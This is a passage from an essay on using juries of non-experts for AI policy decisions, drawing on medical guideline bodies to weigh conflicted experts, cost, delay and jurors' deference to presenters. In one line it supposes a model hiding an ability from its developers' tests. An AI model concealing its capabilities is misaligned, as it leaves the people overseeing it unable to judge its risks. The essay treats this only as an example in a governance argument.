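The Institute of Medicine accepted part of this objection. It noted that experts may know things about how researchers designed and ran a study that are hard to find elsewhere, and may have no substitutes. It proposed using them as consultants and reviewers. Canada's task force on preventive care does much the same, as in its *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period*. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* gives the example of a WHO guideline on avian influenza, for which methodologists without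 conflicts prepared the evidence summaries and chaired the committee.

Experts with conflicts can give a panel facts without having a vote. If a developer's tests took three weeks, the panel can use that information just as well whether the developer's employee is a witness or a voting member. Confidential facts don't justify giving the employee a vote either. She could base her vote on facts she can't disclose, but the other members couldn't tell whether she was voting to protect her shares.

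It works less well for skilled interpretation. An engineer who has spent years with a company's models may suspect from a test result that a model is hiding an ability, without being able to explain exactly why. A 20-minute presentation won't convey all of that skill. Experts may also put in less effort if they can't vote. One specialist told Neumann that some colleagues "felt so cut off by the policy" that they never became fully engaged, and three of the methodologists feared that the guideline had suffered as a result.

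Many policy questions end in a value judgment, such as how many months of delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. Developers' staff have no special expertise in making that judgment, so a jury that understands the facts loses little by excluding them from this step.

The evidence from medicine on whether outsiders make worse decisions is only indirect. Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of the FDA's committees fell sharply when a change in the law in effect removed members with conflicts. That is a real loss, but those experts lost their seats altogether, whereas a jury would still hear from them. A review cited by the Institute of Medicine found that people who perform a procedure are more likely to consider it appropriate than people who don't. In five studies, groups drawn from several disciplines were generally more cautious than groups from one. These findings show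 that specialists and outsiders judge differently, but not which of them is right.

AI conveners could collect better evidence by asking jurors and developers' staff, before the presentations, to forecast a few results that will be known within months, such as the next models' scores on a public test. If the staff's forecasts were much more accurate, the jury would have reason to give more weight to their account of the facts. That alone wouldn't justify giving the staff a vote, because they could still have a stake in the policy.

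For estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, a survey is still a better choice than a jury.

A panel can also lose support if it leaves experts out of decisions. Healthy Debate's *Why screening guideline committees should not include ‘experts’ as voting members* (2024) defends the Canadian task force's approach, arguing that specialists see the worst cases of the disease they treat and understandably want more screening. Critics of the task force wanted it to include experts on each topic or disband. In spring 2024 it drew heavy criticism for keeping 50 as the minimum age for mammograms when experts had advised 40, according to CFJC Today's *Health screening task force to re-launch next spring* (2025). The government ordered a review, which called for reform in June 2025, and planned to relaunch the task force the following spring.

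None of this shows that the task force was wrong about mammograms. But an AI jury that decided against developers should expect them to say the jurors didn't understand the technology. It would be in a stronger position if it had published the developers' evidence and explained, point by point, why it wasn't persuaded.

### Cost and delay

In 2012, WHO told its staff to allow at least $300,000 for a standard guideline, including systematic reviews and a meeting. It also told them to expect at least nine to 12 months of work, even if someone had already reviewed all the evidence. A jury would add relatively little. Ten jurors paid $1,000 a day for six days of reading and meetings would cost $60,000. But many AI surveys and statements don't include a full evidence review, so for their conveners the review would be the main new expense.

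The chest physicians' approach takes longer. Their panels began work after the summer of 2009, and the guideline came out in February 2012. An AI report that took two and a half years would describe models that developers had since replaced several times. A company that opposes a rule also benefits from each month of delay.

WHO has a faster format for emergencies called rapid advice. Staff do most of the work, consult outside experts and aim to finish within one to three months. The advice carries a date by which WHO must update it or let it lapse. Such a date would be useful for any recommendation about AI. A convener could also save time by recruiting a standing pool of jurors, updating their declarations every year and calling on them when a question comes up. The pool would need new members regularly, because jurors who spend years around AI developers may start getting job offers from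 them.

### Jurors who defer to the presenters

Jurors who know little about AI may agree with the most impressive presenter. A conflicted expert would then still be making the decision, but it would look independent because it came from a jury.

This can harm the decision even if the presenter knows more than any of the jurors. Suppose that each of 11 jurors, judging alone, would answer a yes-or-no question correctly 65% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If they all follow a presenter who is right 75% of the time, the jury will be right only 75% of the time. In practice, the advantage of independent judgment is smaller because jurors who hear the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, but it disappears if they all follow one person.

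The convener can reduce the risk by inviting presenters who disagree and letting them question each other in front of the jury. A non-voting methodologist can stay for the closed session to answer questions about the evidence. The jurors should vote in private, since people in the lottery experiments found it easier to reject an adviser's suggestion when the adviser couldn't see their choice.

Private votes before and after the presentations would show how much the presenters changed jurors' views. Suppose 4 of 11 jurors favour mandatory testing after reading the evidence summary, and 10 favour it after hearing from a company that sells tests. The jurors may have learned something important, or the company may just have been persuasive. Before the vote becomes final, the chair should ask those who switched to write down which piece of evidence changed their minds, and have the methodologist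 check it.
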